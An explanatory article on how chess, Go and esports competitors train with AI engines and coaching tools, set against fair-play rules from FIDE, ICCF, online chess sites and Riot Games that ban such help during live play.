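# Using AI to Train for Contests That Ban It During Play

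## What fair-play rules ban, and when

Competitors in chess, video games, debate and quizzes do much of their training with artificial intelligence, using it to prepare openings, review finished games, research arguments and drill facts. Most of their contests forbid the same help once a game, match or round has begun. Live play is the period when such a ban applies, from the start of the contest to its end, and preparation is study outside that period. The division is clearest in chess, because a program that runs on an ordinary phone plays far better than any human.

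A chess player may use an engine, a program that calculates and rates moves, before and after a tournament game but not during it. For example, a club player with a game at two in the afternoon might spend breakfast studying a position that her opponent likes to reach. She asks the engine for White's best move, and it returns a move and an evaluation. The evaluation measures one side's advantage in pawns, so +0.50 means that White is better by about half a pawn. She learns the move and a few that follow it, but when the position appears on the board at three o'clock, she has forgotten them all. If she now looks up the position with the same engine on her phone in the toilet, she is cheating. By seven the game is over, and she may look it up again. She can also run the whole game through the engine to see her centipawn loss, which is how much worse each of her moves was than the engine's best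 one, in hundredths of a pawn.

Some rules treat two other tools differently from engines. An opening explorer is a database of past games that shows which moves players have chosen from a position and how those games ended, without engine advice. A tablebase records perfect endgame play, now for every position with up to seven pieces on the board, so a player who looks up a position in it needs no judgement.

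### The rules on the board and online

The international chess federation's current Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), which took effect in January 2023, cover over-the-board play, with both players in the same room. Article 11.3.1 forbids players, "during play", to use notes, sources of information or advice, or to analyse any game on another chessboard. Article 11.3.2 forbids them to have an electronic device in the playing venue during a game unless the arbiter has specifically approved it. The venue includes the toilets and the refreshment area. An event may let players keep a device in a bag if they switch it off completely. A player who evidently has a device on their person loses the game, unless the event has set a milder penalty.

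So the second clause reaches further than the first, since she can lose without having looked at anything. The reason is probably that an arbiter can find a phone far more easily than prove what somebody read on it. An earlier wording, in FIDE's 2014 *Changes of the article 11.3.b. of the Laws of Chess*, made the worry about outside help explicit by naming phones, means of communication and "any device capable of suggesting chess moves".

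FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) distinguish between possessing an electronic device and using one. They define cheating as the deliberate use of electronic devices or other sources of information or advice "during a game". The definition also covers match-fixing, false identity and similar manipulation. Bringing a phone into the hall is a separate, lesser violation. Attempts count as cheating, so a player who tries to consult an engine during a game but gets no signal has still cheated.

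Both texts are under revision to some degree. In FIDE's *Laws of Chess re-write process* (2025), the Rules Commission suggested that the General Assembly approve new Laws in 2026. The Council instead sent the draft to a working group, according to the decisions FIDE (2026) published in August. The published list of decisions from the September assembly (FIDE, 2026) contains no new Laws, so the 2023 edition still applies. FIDE (2025) also approved an update to the Fair Play Commission's separate definitions in December 2025, so the 2024 wording of the regulations may no longer be current for every term.

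Online platforms set their own rules, which agree with FIDE's for games finished in one sitting. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* (2024) bans engines, browser extensions, tablebases, help from other people and any automated "blunder checking" of a game in progress. Lichess' *Fair Play* prohibits external assistance during a game if it improves the player's knowledge or calculation or gives some other unfair advantage. A grid on the same page rules out engines, explorers, books, tablebases and advice in every real-time game, including casual ones. World Chess' *Fair Play Policy* has much the same list. All of these are outside assistance, meaning advice or information from a person, book, program or device that the rules do not allow a competitor to use during live play. Real-time assistance is outside assistance from software that responds to the current position on the board (or to the current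 hand, question or speech in other contests).

The two largest exceptions are for games against computers, where there is no human opponent to cheat. Chess.com does not apply its policy to games against its own bots, and Lichess lets players use anything except automated move entry against its built-in computer opponent. Using engine hints in these games is practice, even if the game is timed.

### Why the ban attaches to time

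None of these rules limits what a player may know. A player could memorise forty moves of engine analysis before a game, and an arbiter who learned of it would have no grounds to object. In an annex to the regulations, FIDE explains "other sources of information" as data from sources other than the player during the game, and gives books, notes, coaches and spectators as examples. A remembered line doesn't fit that description because its source during the game is the player.

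It is debatable whether the difference between engine help before a game and during it is real or just convenient. Suppose a chess player's engine finds a strong new idea at move 17 while she is preparing, and in the game she plays its moves from memory through move 24, when her opponent is lost. Eight of her moves came from a program, and she may not understand why they work. If a friend had whispered the same eight moves to her during the game, the position on the board would be identical, and it is hard to see how the machine's share of the work would be any smaller when she memorized them.

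This objection is partly right. Chess.com's list of rules begins with "All of your moves must be your own", and if "your own" means that the player thought of the move, then much respectable opening play breaks the rule, as does any move learned from a coach or a book. A rule about where moves come from would have to ban study, which nobody proposes.

The objection leaves out the opponent. A memorised line is fixed before the game starts, so if the opponent plays a move the player did not study, the line is useless and she has to think. A whisperer with an engine can answer the new move as readily as the old one. She also had to guess which positions would come up, choose which to learn and recall them under pressure, and chess players can be better or worse at each of these. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* describes cheating as a decision not to play with one's own abilities. That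 is a better description than the one about moves, because it separates recalling a line, which uses the player's own memory, from getting moves from a friend behind a pillar.

A ban that applies only during play also leaves both players free to prepare with an engine beforehand. In practice, a professional with a paid analyst can prepare more than an amateur who studies after work, and the ban doesn't change that. It only ensures that neither player receives anything new once play has begun. An arbiter can enforce this because devices, notes and conversations are visible, at least in principle. Nobody can inspect a player's memory to determine what came from an engine.

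Article 11.3.1 bars a player from consulting notes she wrote herself and from trying out moves on a second board, which gives her no outside information. These bans would be odd if the rule protected authorship, but they make sense if its purpose is to have each player work from the position and from memory until the game ends.

Fair-play rules apply to any game still in progress, including games the player is not in. Once she has finished her own game, FIDE counts her as a spectator, and the annex lists spectators among the possible sources of forbidden information. She can go outside and review her game with an engine, but she cannot come back and share what she found with a clubmate who is still playing a similar position.

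### Games that last for weeks

In correspondence chess, players send each other moves over days or weeks, from home, with no arbiter present. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) normally gives each player in its server games 50 days for every ten moves. Unlike FIDE's rules, the ICCF rules that took effect in January let players consult any publicly available source before they decide on a move, including engines, books, game databases and tablebases (ICCF, 2026). Players may not consult another person about a game in progress, except that in team events, team members may confer with each other and their captain. Any event that counts for ICCF ratings must now expressly allow computers, so a national federation cannot run a rated event that bans them.

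In the same paragraph, the correspondence federation says players "must decide their own moves". Chess.com has a rule with almost the same wording, but there it rules out engine help. The federation considers a move the player's own if the player made the final choice, however much engine advice they used.

Chess.com and Lichess both host slow games too, and both stop halfway. In Chess.com's Daily games and in Lichess correspondence, a player may use an opening explorer and opening books but no engine and no tablebase. Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions* note the contrast with the correspondence federation directly. (Chess.com keeps the label "Live" for its faster games, but a Daily game is live play in the sense used above for as long as it lasts, with a shorter list of forbidden help.)

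| Contest | Engine | Opening books and explorers | Tablebase | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDE, over the board | No | No | No | No |
| Chess.com and Lichess, real-time games | No | No | No | No |
| Chess.com Daily and Lichess correspondence | No | Yes | No | No |
| ICCF correspondence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only within a team, in team events |

Neither the federation nor Lichess can watch players at home, yet the federation permits engines and Lichess bans them. Players often say the federation permits engines because it gave up trying to police games that last for months, and that may well be part of the reason. But the difference in rules suggests that each body is choosing what sort of contest it wants to run. One American club, CCLA, offers both sorts. Under its *Rules of Play*, entrants may use published works and databases in both "Traditional" and "Advanced" games, but may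 use engines only in "Advanced" games.

An earlier version of Lichess' *Terms of Service* defined cheating as using anything other than one's own knowledge to gain an advantage, but made an exception for casual games in which the opponent consented. The current grid has no such exception. FIDE (2021) defined online cheating in general terms as behaviour that gains an advantage the player is not supposed to have "according to the game rules". This definition is nearly circular, but it is accurate because only the agreement between the two players makes using an engine unfair.

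The halfway rule is harder to apply than either extreme, partly because preparation and live play can overlap. In a Lichess forum thread, *Is it allowed to analyze a correspondence game position with a computer?*, a user described a player whose correspondence game has reached move ten or twelve. The player then finishes a quick game that passed through the same position and reviews it with an engine. Without intending to cheat, the player has now had an engine rate a position from a game still in progress. Another user called this a grey area and pointed out that people preparing for a tournament could fairly complain if one slow game kept them from studying an opening for weeks. Read literally, Lichess's ban on help that improves a player's knowledge while a game is ongoing would have that effect.

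It is also unclear what counts as a book. A participant in the Lichess thread *can we please clarify the rules regarding the use of books* asked whether a player may use an opening book during a correspondence game if she built it earlier with an engine, and whether a permitted book may contain evaluations. When another user, corvusmellori, asked which databases were acceptable, forum users replied that annotated databases were, and so was a collection of training games played by the engine Leela. They also approved the website ChessDB.cn, provided it is a collection of games. But according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, that site provides neural-network evaluations of every opening move, which makes it look much more like an engine with its answers stored in advance. The forum users' opinions do not bind Lichess, but they show how much machine analysis can enter a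 game through a permitted book. A player who wants to be safe should ask the site before the game starts.

### Other contests

Esports, debate and quiz organisers set different limits, and a few restrict preparation as well as play. The trading-card game Grand Archive nearly reverses the chess rule. Under its rules on the *Use of Electronic Devices*, players may look up cards in an online index during a match if the device is in plain view of everyone in the match. They may not use a device while drafting cards or building a deck.

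## How chess players train with engines

Chess players may use engines freely between games, and they usually use them to prepare openings, review finished games and drill. An engine can find a strong move in almost any position within seconds. But players have to compete without it, so the hard part is deciding which of its moves are worth learning and then learning them.

### Preparing an opening

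The club player who studied over breakfast had forgotten everything by three o'clock. Suppose she learns her next pairing several days ahead. She starts by collecting her opponent's games. The opening explorer on Lichess can show statistics for any one player on the site, and a separate collection holds about 2.6 million over-the-board games by strong players.

She will have White, and she sees that as Black he nearly always reaches the same position: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6, which players call the Two Knights Defence. (N, B, R and Q stand for knight, bishop, rook and queen, a bare square means a pawn move, x marks a capture and O-O is castling on the king's side.)

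She now runs the engine on this position and asks for several moves instead of one. The free engine Stockfish rates 4.Ng5 and 4.d3 at about +0.2 and 4.d4 at about 0.0. The numbers vary with the engine version and search length, and 4.Ng5 and 4.d3 sometimes switch order, but 4.d4 usually ranks below both.

She may well choose 4.d4 anyway if her opponent has faced it only twice but has faced 4.Ng5 and 4.d3 dozens of times. One natural continuation is 4...exd4 5.O-O Nxe4 6.Re1 d5 7.Bxd5 Qxd5 8.Nc3. White's last move looks like a blunder because Black's pawn on d4 can take the knight, but that capture opens the line between the two queens and lets White win Black's queen for a knight. Black's knight on e4 cannot take either, because it is shielding his king from White's rook. He therefore has to move his queen, and White regains her piece by taking the knight on e4. The game is still about level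 after 8...Qa5 or one of a couple of other queen moves, but he has to work this out with his clock running, whereas she already did so on Tuesday.

Whether that is worth a fifth of a pawn depends on how much more likely he is to go wrong. Suppose that going wrong in this line worsens his position by a whole pawn on average, and let p be the extra chance that he does so here, compared with the lines he knows. She gains about p × 1.00 and gives up 0.20, so 4.d4 is the better choice once p passes one in five. This is crude, since she can only guess at p and an extra pawn matters more in some positions than in others. It does suggest why club players can make eccentric choices more freely than grandmasters. A grandmaster would know 8...Qa5 or find it, and White's small advantage would be gone.

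Next she extends the line by preparing an answer to each sensible reply, such as Black playing 5...Bc5 instead of taking on e4. She stores her moves in a spaced repetition program, which shows her a position and has her play the move from memory. Each time she is right, the program waits longer before showing the position again, perhaps a day, then three days, then a week or more. If she gets it wrong, the position comes back the next day. She therefore spends more of her time on the moves she is most likely to forget. The work is tedious, and many of the moves she memorizes never come up in a game.

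### Reviewing a finished game

After a game, a player can request an engine review, which usually takes 30 to 90 seconds on Lichess. The engine evaluates every position, and the site marks her inaccuracies, mistakes and blunders and graphs the evaluation. If she is playing White and the best move would have kept the evaluation at +0.40, but her move lowered it to −0.80, she lost 1.20 pawns, or 120 centipawns. Her average centipawn loss is the total of these losses divided by her number of moves. For example, losing 1,200 centipawns over 40 moves gives an average of 30.

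The average is a poor guide to what went wrong. The 120-centipawn error adds only 3 to it, and a player who loses 30 centipawns on every move gets the same figure as one who plays thirty-nine perfect moves and one disastrous one. She needs to find the turning point, the move at which the likely result changed. The graph usually drops sharply there, though not every sharp drop matters. A 300-centipawn drop from +9 to +6 still leaves her winning easily, while a 200-centipawn drop from +0.5 to −1.5 may lose the game.

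Then she has to explain the turning point to herself, which is the step where an engine helps least. It shows a better move and a series of further moves without explaining them. One way to find the reason is to replay her original move on the analysis board against the engine and try different defences until she sees what is wrong with her move.

A player can give the position and the engine's lines to a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which can help explain the idea behind the better move and answer follow-up questions at her level. It can also turn the errors from her last ten games into a study plan for the month.

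A language model can also give a fluent explanation that is wrong. It can describe a pinned knight just as convincingly when the knight is not pinned, and early chatbots were notorious for moving pieces that had already left the board. The models of 2026 reason much better in general, but they can still be wrong about a particular position. Much also depends on whether the assistant can run an engine or works from text alone. The safest approach is to take moves and evaluations from the engine, use the language model only to put them into words, and then test its explanation. If the assistant says that a move fails because of a bishop check, the player can play the move and see whether the check exists.

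*Enfoque Odychess* (2025), a Spanish-language study, tested what such tutoring teaches, using a chess course built on generative AI. The group that took the course gained more on a test of chess knowledge than a comparison group, with a reported t(58) of 4.82 and an effect size, d, of 0.79. These figures are inconsistent. The effect size is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, and 58 degrees of freedom implies sixty participants, for whom a t of 4.82 normally means a d of at least 1.24. The course may well have worked, but the size of its benefit is unclear.

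There is better evidence on which games to review. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 players on a large online chess platform and found that they were far more likely to ask for engine feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes lowered it. A closely related paper, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), starts from 1,054,640 games that people played against bots on Lichess. Using bot games makes it easier to tell who asked for a review, because few people besides the player would care about such a game.

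Players chose which games to review, so some of the difference may come from the kind of player who studies losses, or from other differences in the weeks when players did so. It is also puzzling that reviewing a win would do harm. Perhaps a good score from the engine persuades players that they understood more than they did. Still, a player with time to review only one game should probably pick one she lost.

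### Drilling

After reviewing her games with an engine, a player has a list of positions she misplayed, which make good puzzles. She sets them aside for a few days and then tries to find the right move without the engine. Unlike a random collection, these puzzles target the errors she actually makes. Their drawback, as with all puzzles, is that she knows there is something to find, whereas nobody tells her that in a tournament.

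To practice endgames, a player can set up a theoretically won position and try to win it against an engine, which will defend as well as it can. If she only draws, a tablebase shows exactly which move turned the win into a draw.

Ordinary engines are less useful as opponents for whole games. At full strength they beat her easily, and many weakened versions play strong moves mixed with occasional bad ones that such a strong player would rarely make. To address this, researchers trained Maia, a family of neural networks, on Lichess games to predict the move that a human of a given rating would play, which is often not the best one. Maia's mistakes tend to be ones a club player would make. She can practise punishing mistakes that her opponents really make, or give Maia the position after 8.Nc3 to estimate roughly how often a player of her opponent's rating goes wrong.

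### Whether practice against machines transfers

Chess players train with engines to beat other people, so the useful studies measure play against people. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses the Cold War as a natural experiment. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but a Western embargo on electronics and the lack of any Soviet equivalent largely kept them out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. The study uses data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000 to test whether Western players pulled ahead while only they could buy the machines.

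Players who lived where chess computers were on sale gained about eleven points on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess uses to predict results. This small edge raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 percent to about 51.6 percent. The estimate includes players who never used a chess computer, so the gain for those who trained with one was probably larger.

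Gaessler and Piezunka found gains only among players weaker than the best chess computer on sale that year. Much else changed for Soviet players in 1989, but it is hard to see why politics would have helped only the weaker players. The benefit was also about a quarter smaller in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player, where human opponents were easier to find. Another check gives weaker evidence. Early computers were better opponents when they played Black, so people practised mostly with White. Western players seemed to improve more with White, but the difference was not statistically significant.

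However, players with access to computers were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunder, which the study defined as a move in the worst tenth by centipawn loss. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a machine might train people better if it sometimes blundered. Maia, which predicts human errors well, is close to this, but its accuracy is not yet evidence that practising against such errors improves anyone's results.

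### Help on demand

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a field experiment on how much help players should be able to get while they practise. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they recruited 216 chess-club members for twelve weeks of online training. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Each received $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

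Everyone played practice games against an engine matched to their level. At critical moments, the app alerted them that the position contained an optimal move, without revealing it. After they moved, the app confirmed that they had found the optimal move or showed it to them with an explanation. The researchers then randomly assigned some players to a version with an extra button that showed the best move on demand. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform, includes screenshots of this button.

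INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis's own account, reports that players without the AI-help button improved by 64 percent and players with it by 30 percent. He does not say what score these percentages are based on, so they shouldn't be compared with Gaessler and Piezunka's eleven Elo points. The difference between the two groups is still striking, since only the button set them apart. Players with the button did better in practice games but worse once they had to play without it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the gap remained in tests several weeks later.

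Requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to eleven in the last. The players with the button also completed 24 percent fewer practice games, so part of their shortfall may be due to less practice. But if learning were proportional to games played, playing fewer games would only lower the 64 percent to about 49, leaving more than half of the gap unexplained. Most of the harm came from requests in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests in trivial or hopeless positions made little difference.

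Stronger players over-used the button as well. It did less harm to those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but it still did some. The players knew this, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Glessmer reports that when the researchers asked this group what they would choose for future training, the most popular answer was no tips at all, chosen by 40 percent.

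Both groups learned more than club members who had stayed out of the programme, so the results don't suggest that training with the button was worse than not training. Those members were not a randomised comparison, however, and may have been less keen. A player who keeps pressing the button is still practising a way of playing that no tournament allows, so she should try to find a move herself before she looks at the engine's.

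### What the strongest players learn

Club players can learn a lot from almost any competent source, so professionals are a harder test of whether training with AI helps. The clearest result for professionals comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. Go programs were weaker than the best humans until March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Other players gained access to strong programs over the following year or so.

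*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first sixty moves of a game. A superhuman program estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's best move. Move quality stayed fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply.

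They also marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in the database. Before 2016, these novel moves were worse than the same player's other moves at the same stage by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the professionals had just memorised what the programs play. They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched the program's choice, and the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21, and so did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. These tests rule out memorised whole openings as the explanation. They are less good at ruling out memorised local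 patterns, because a pattern in one corner can recur on a board that is otherwise new, and a player may know the reply by heart.

A simple before-and-after comparison could also pick up the effects of anything else that changed in Go around 2016. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a separate study that helps address this problem. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

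In chess, Bilalić and colleagues analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that play improved steadily over four decades, with no comparable jump. The youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived, but the neural-network engines of the late 2010s have had no significant effect on the best players so far. The most likely reason is that chess professionals already had superhuman engines by then, whereas Go players went from having no useful engine to having a superb one almost at once.

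Engines might still use ideas that no human has learned. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network computes a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it rejected, and looked for the simplest direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program to learn, and if it reflected something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one example, most players would continue with a rook capture near the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulled its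 queen back and regrouped on the other side of the board.

Four top grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones, and solved a new set. The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. These percentages fit tests of only twelve puzzles for three of the grandmasters and sixteen for the fourth, which makes 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no untaught group took the same tests, so some of the gain could be from warming up. It is encouraging that players this strong learned anything from a few dozen examples, but the tests didn't measure whether they won more games because of it.

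### Memory, money and Chess960

Many players complain that engines have made opening preparation a matter of memory and money. A professional can arrive having memorized twenty moves of analysis that an assistant found on rented computers, while his opponent has to work out the replies during the game.

Money matters less in engine training than it used to. Stockfish is free, and Lichess offers free, unlimited analysis, although *Who Benefits from AI?* notes that competitors such as Chess.com put similar features behind a paywall. In Gaessler and Piezunka's data, weaker players and those with few human opponents gained most from chess computers, which suggests that cheap machines narrow some gaps. But players with money can still pay for an analyst's time. Free tools may also help stronger players most, since Riedl and Bogert found that higher-skilled players asked for engine feedback more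 often.

The part about memory is harder to answer. A player needs judgement to choose 4.d4 against a particular opponent, but only memory to play the next four moves, and at the top level memorised moves can continue well past move twenty. The most direct remedy is Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank before each game, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. The bishops can stand in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, the queen then has 6 squares, the two knights have 10 pairs of squares, and the rooks and king must fill the rest in a fixed order. That makes 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, too many for anyone to prepare in depth. If the organisers draw the position shortly before play, her file of Two Knights analysis won't help her.

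The format has gained standing under the name Freestyle. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and the entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner launched an elite Freestyle tour in 2025 and quarrelled with FIDE over who could award a world title. The two sides then reached an agreement, and an official FIDE Freestyle world championship took place in Germany in February 2026. The classical world championship and nearly all club and tournament chess still use the traditional starting position.

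Not everyone wants to play Chess960. Some players enjoy opening theory, and some of the 960 starting positions give White a bigger advantage than the standard one. Shuffling the pieces makes preparing with an engine much less valuable, but engines play Chess960 extremely well, so a hidden phone would be just as useful during a game.

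## Esports: coaching software before, during and after a match

Esports are organised video game competitions. Players review finished matches and drill their weaknesses much as chess players do, but they have no equivalent of a chess engine. In a team shooter, ten people act at once, most of them out of each other's sight, and no program can identify the best action as reliably as an engine identifies the best chess move. Coaching software relies mostly on records of past matches and comparisons with other players, so its advice is easier to doubt.

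### From a lost match to a drill

In League of Legends, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a champion. Suppose a player loses a 32-minute match and opens a coaching tool afterwards. The tool fetches the match record from the publisher, Riot Games, including every player's gold and position at each minute and the time and place of each death. Gold buys equipment, so it shows roughly who is ahead. The player led his direct opponent by 400 gold at minute 15 but trailed by 1,900 at minute 25, and four of his seven deaths came in those ten minutes.

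He watches those ten minutes of the replay and finds that before three of the four deaths, he had stayed in a fight after two teammates had died. He tags his deaths in the last twenty matches the same way and finds the pattern in 42 out of 120, or 35 percent. It is evidently a habit, so for the next ten matches he gives himself one task, to count his living teammates before he commits to a fight. Then he checks whether the share of these deaths has fallen.

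The statistics alone would have been a poor guide for the player. Players die less in matches they win, but partly because they are winning, so advice to die less would have been little help. The replay can show enemies who were hidden from him during the match, so criticism based on their positions is useful only if he could have guessed where they were.

Some tools add an AI coach that explains the diagnosis in words. VGC's *Xbox has scrapped its Copilot AI companion on consoles, Asha Sharma says* quotes an example from a Microsoft demonstration with the team shooter Overwatch, in which a player died early in a fight and asked what had happened. The assistant answered, "You stayed in the fight too long after your teammates were down", and recommended retreating to regroup next time. The comment is sensible, and a player can check it against the recording in a few seconds.

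Drills isolate one skill. An aim trainer puts targets on the screen and records how quickly and accurately the player hits them. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, players rehearse build orders, which are lists of what to build and when. PC Gamer's *Razer has released a backseat gaming AI bot called Ava* (2025) says a voice reading out a build order would have helped its writer in solo practice. He was less sure how he would feel about having it in a live match against another person.

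### Riot's test

Unlike chess, an esports game has an owner, and its publisher can decide what outside software may do with it, including between matches. Riot Games' *Developer API Policy* for VALORANT, a shooter for two teams of five, contains an unusually clear test. It prohibits in-game apps and overlays (windows drawn on top of the game) if their real-time data would immediately improve a player's performance by changing what the player does, for example through an instruction to "go here now". It contrasts these with software that changes behaviour through reflection, by coaching the player "game over game". Approved uses include training tools that show players their own match histories, as long as the players opt in.

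Riot Games' *Third Party Applications* applies the same idea to the company's other games. Riot objects to software "drawing conclusions for you during gameplay" and asks people to play first and analyse later. The restriction applies from the moment a player presses "Play" until they log off.

Riot Games' *Developer API Policy* for League of Legends allows overlays that show static data available before the game. It prohibits apps that dictate decisions or supply information about the current session that the player would not otherwise have. The table applies the VALORANT test to five common features, some of which are specific to League, and then shows whether League allows them. In League, the jungle is the area where neutral monsters live, and they return some time after a player kills them. An ultimate is a champion's strongest ability, which the champion can use again only after a long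 wait, or cooldown.

| Feature | Does it change play at once? | Position in League of Legends |
|---|---|---|
| Jungle timer, counting down to the monsters' return | Yes | Riot still allowed it in May 2025, but was reconsidering |
| Enemy ultimate tracker | Yes | Banned since March 2025 |
| Pre-match build guide | No, if its contents are fixed before the match | Allowed if it leaves the player a choice |
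| Voice advice in a fight | Yes | Not allowed |
| Post-match report | No | Allowed for the player's own matches |

Riot lets a League player keep a build guide, a list of recommended equipment, on the screen throughout the match, while FIDE forbids a chess player to look at her own notes during a game. Riot is mainly concerned with real-time assistance, and a fixed list cannot take account of what the enemy has just bought. The League policy adds that products may highlight an important decision and offer several options but may not remove the decision.

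Whether advice is allowed can also depend on when it is given. Microsoft's assistant explained the death in Overwatch while the match was still going on. The player would be back in a fight within seconds, so "next time" could mean later in the same match. In a Riot game, that comment would probably break the rule against drawing conclusions during play. The same comment in a post-match report half an hour later would be ordinary coaching.

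### Is keeping track a skill?

Riot had not always applied its test strictly in League. Stewart reports in *LoL caster CaptainFlowers calls out Riot over third-party tools* that in March 2025 Riot made app developers remove timers that tracked enemy ultimates. Two months later it stopped third-party apps from showing advertisements in the loading screen, the client and the game. Clayton "CaptainFlowers" Raines, who commentates on professional matches, responded that Riot should get rid of in-game overlays altogether. He argued that tracking cooldowns and jungle monsters "is part of player skill", and that software should do it only if Riot built the function into the game for everyone.

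Drew Levin, League's head of product, pointed out that the ultimate trackers were already gone and said Riot was discussing jungle timers internally. At that point Riot still treated jungle monsters and summoner spells differently from ultimates. Summoner spells are two extra abilities each player picks before the match. The best known is Flash, a short teleport with a basic cooldown of 300 seconds. A player who sees an opponent use Flash at 8:20 can work out that it should be back at 13:20.

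Ultimates are harder because equipment shortens their cooldowns. League calculates the wait as

cooldown = base cooldown × 100 / (100 + ability haste),

where ability haste is a number that a champion gains mainly from items. An ultimate with a base cooldown of 120 seconds takes 100 seconds to return at 20 haste and 80 seconds at 50. The base also falls as the champion gains levels. A tracker that gets this right has noticed the enemy's equipment and worked out what it implies, which is more than a stopwatch does. The distinction is not perfect, though, because some equipment shortens the wait for Flash as well.

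There is a reasonable case for letting software do the simpler sums. Most people don't admire a player for adding five minutes to a clock reading, and a player who knows that an enemy has no Flash must still work out how to exploit it. Players used to type the time into the team chat and calculate from there, so the information was never secret. Riot has added timers to the game for some of the most important monsters, which suggests that it does not consider all such bookkeeping part of the contest.

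The sum is easy, but a player also has to notice the Flash in the middle of a fight, remember it for five minutes while doing other things, and think of it again at the right moment. Attention is scarce in these games, and a timer frees some of it for other uses. Riot Games' *Developer API Policy* for 2XKO, its tag-team fighting game, prohibits products that bypass a test of skill, and explicitly lists tracking diverse information over a short period among the possible tests.

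Raines's criterion is practical here because it doesn't require anyone to settle which mental tasks count as skill. A timer that Riot builds into the game changes the contest for both teams, while a timer supplied by an app helps only the people who installed it. Whether the timer improves the game is then a design question that Riot could reasonably decide either way.

The restrictions have since moved in his direction. Overwolf, a company whose platform hosts many in-game apps, gives developers a list of what it will not accept. Overwolf's *Riot Games compliance* rules out these features in League:

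- timers for enemy ultimates, other enemy abilities or enemy summoner spells
- alerts that a champion has just become much stronger, for example by reaching level 6
- notices that dictate an action, such as telling the player to attack an enemy who has fallen behind in levels

It also forbids apps from "facilitating" the tracking of enemy cooldowns with timers. So an app may not even offer a button for the player to press on seeing an enemy use Flash. Since the player would still have to notice the Flash, the rule only makes sense if remembering is part of the contest. The list does not include jungle timers. In VALORANT, Overwolf bars timers during live matches for the spike, the bomb that one team plants and the other tries to defuse.

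### Rules that reach into preparation

The chess player in the earlier examples began her preparation by collecting her opponent's games. Riot Games will not approve a product that helps VALORANT players do the equivalent. Riot calls this scouting and defines it as seeing an opponent's statistics before a match starts. The 2XKO policy also prohibits scouting.

2XKO goes further by limiting general statistics. Developers may not aggregate win rates across large numbers of matches and skill levels, either for champions or for "fuses", the options that determine how a pair of champions works together. They also may not aggregate statistics from ranked games. This rules out websites that show which pairs win most often, although studying such statistics is a basic form of preparation in many other games. Players can still use tools to examine their own match history, and overlays can still show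 static data that was available beforehand. VALORANT allows aggregate statistics that do not identify particular players.

The likely reason is the policies' general rule that products should increase the variety of decisions in the game. If a site publishes the pair of champions with the best win rate, many players will copy it instead of working out which champions suit each other. Riot has similar restrictions elsewhere. Overwolf tells developers not to show win rates for augments, a type of bonus, in the strategy game Teamfight Tactics. In League's ranked solo and duo queue, apps must replace strangers' names with labels such as "Ally 1" while players choose champions. This makes it harder to look up a teammate's record and leave the match before it begins.

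These limits apply to products, and they still allow a great deal of study. A professional team can watch its opponents' broadcast matches and take notes. That takes staff, so a ban on scouting software may hurt small teams more than rich ones. Chess players complain about the same advantage for those with more money. Riot's refusal to approve VALORANT apps designed only for personal use limits this advantage, since a team with programmers cannot get approval for a tool that nobody else can use.

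### Assistants sold for use during play

Two large companies have nevertheless promoted assistants that talk to players while they play. Razer, which makes gaming hardware, showed Project AVA in January 2025 and called it an esports coach. The software monitors the screen and offers spoken hints. According to PC Gamer, it also draws on live event logs, item purchases, public guides and insights from professional players and coaches. Razer demonstrated it with League of Legends but acknowledged that Riot, the game's developer, had not endorsed the software.

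Razer's FAQ for the 2025 version said that AVA was "not designed to contribute to cheating in any way" and that its developers took great care to keep features within each game's terms of service. The company gave the same answer when it marketed the coach as Razer Game Co-AI. It promised that Game Co-AI would give advice through an overlay, a chatbox or the player's headset, and analysis after the match.

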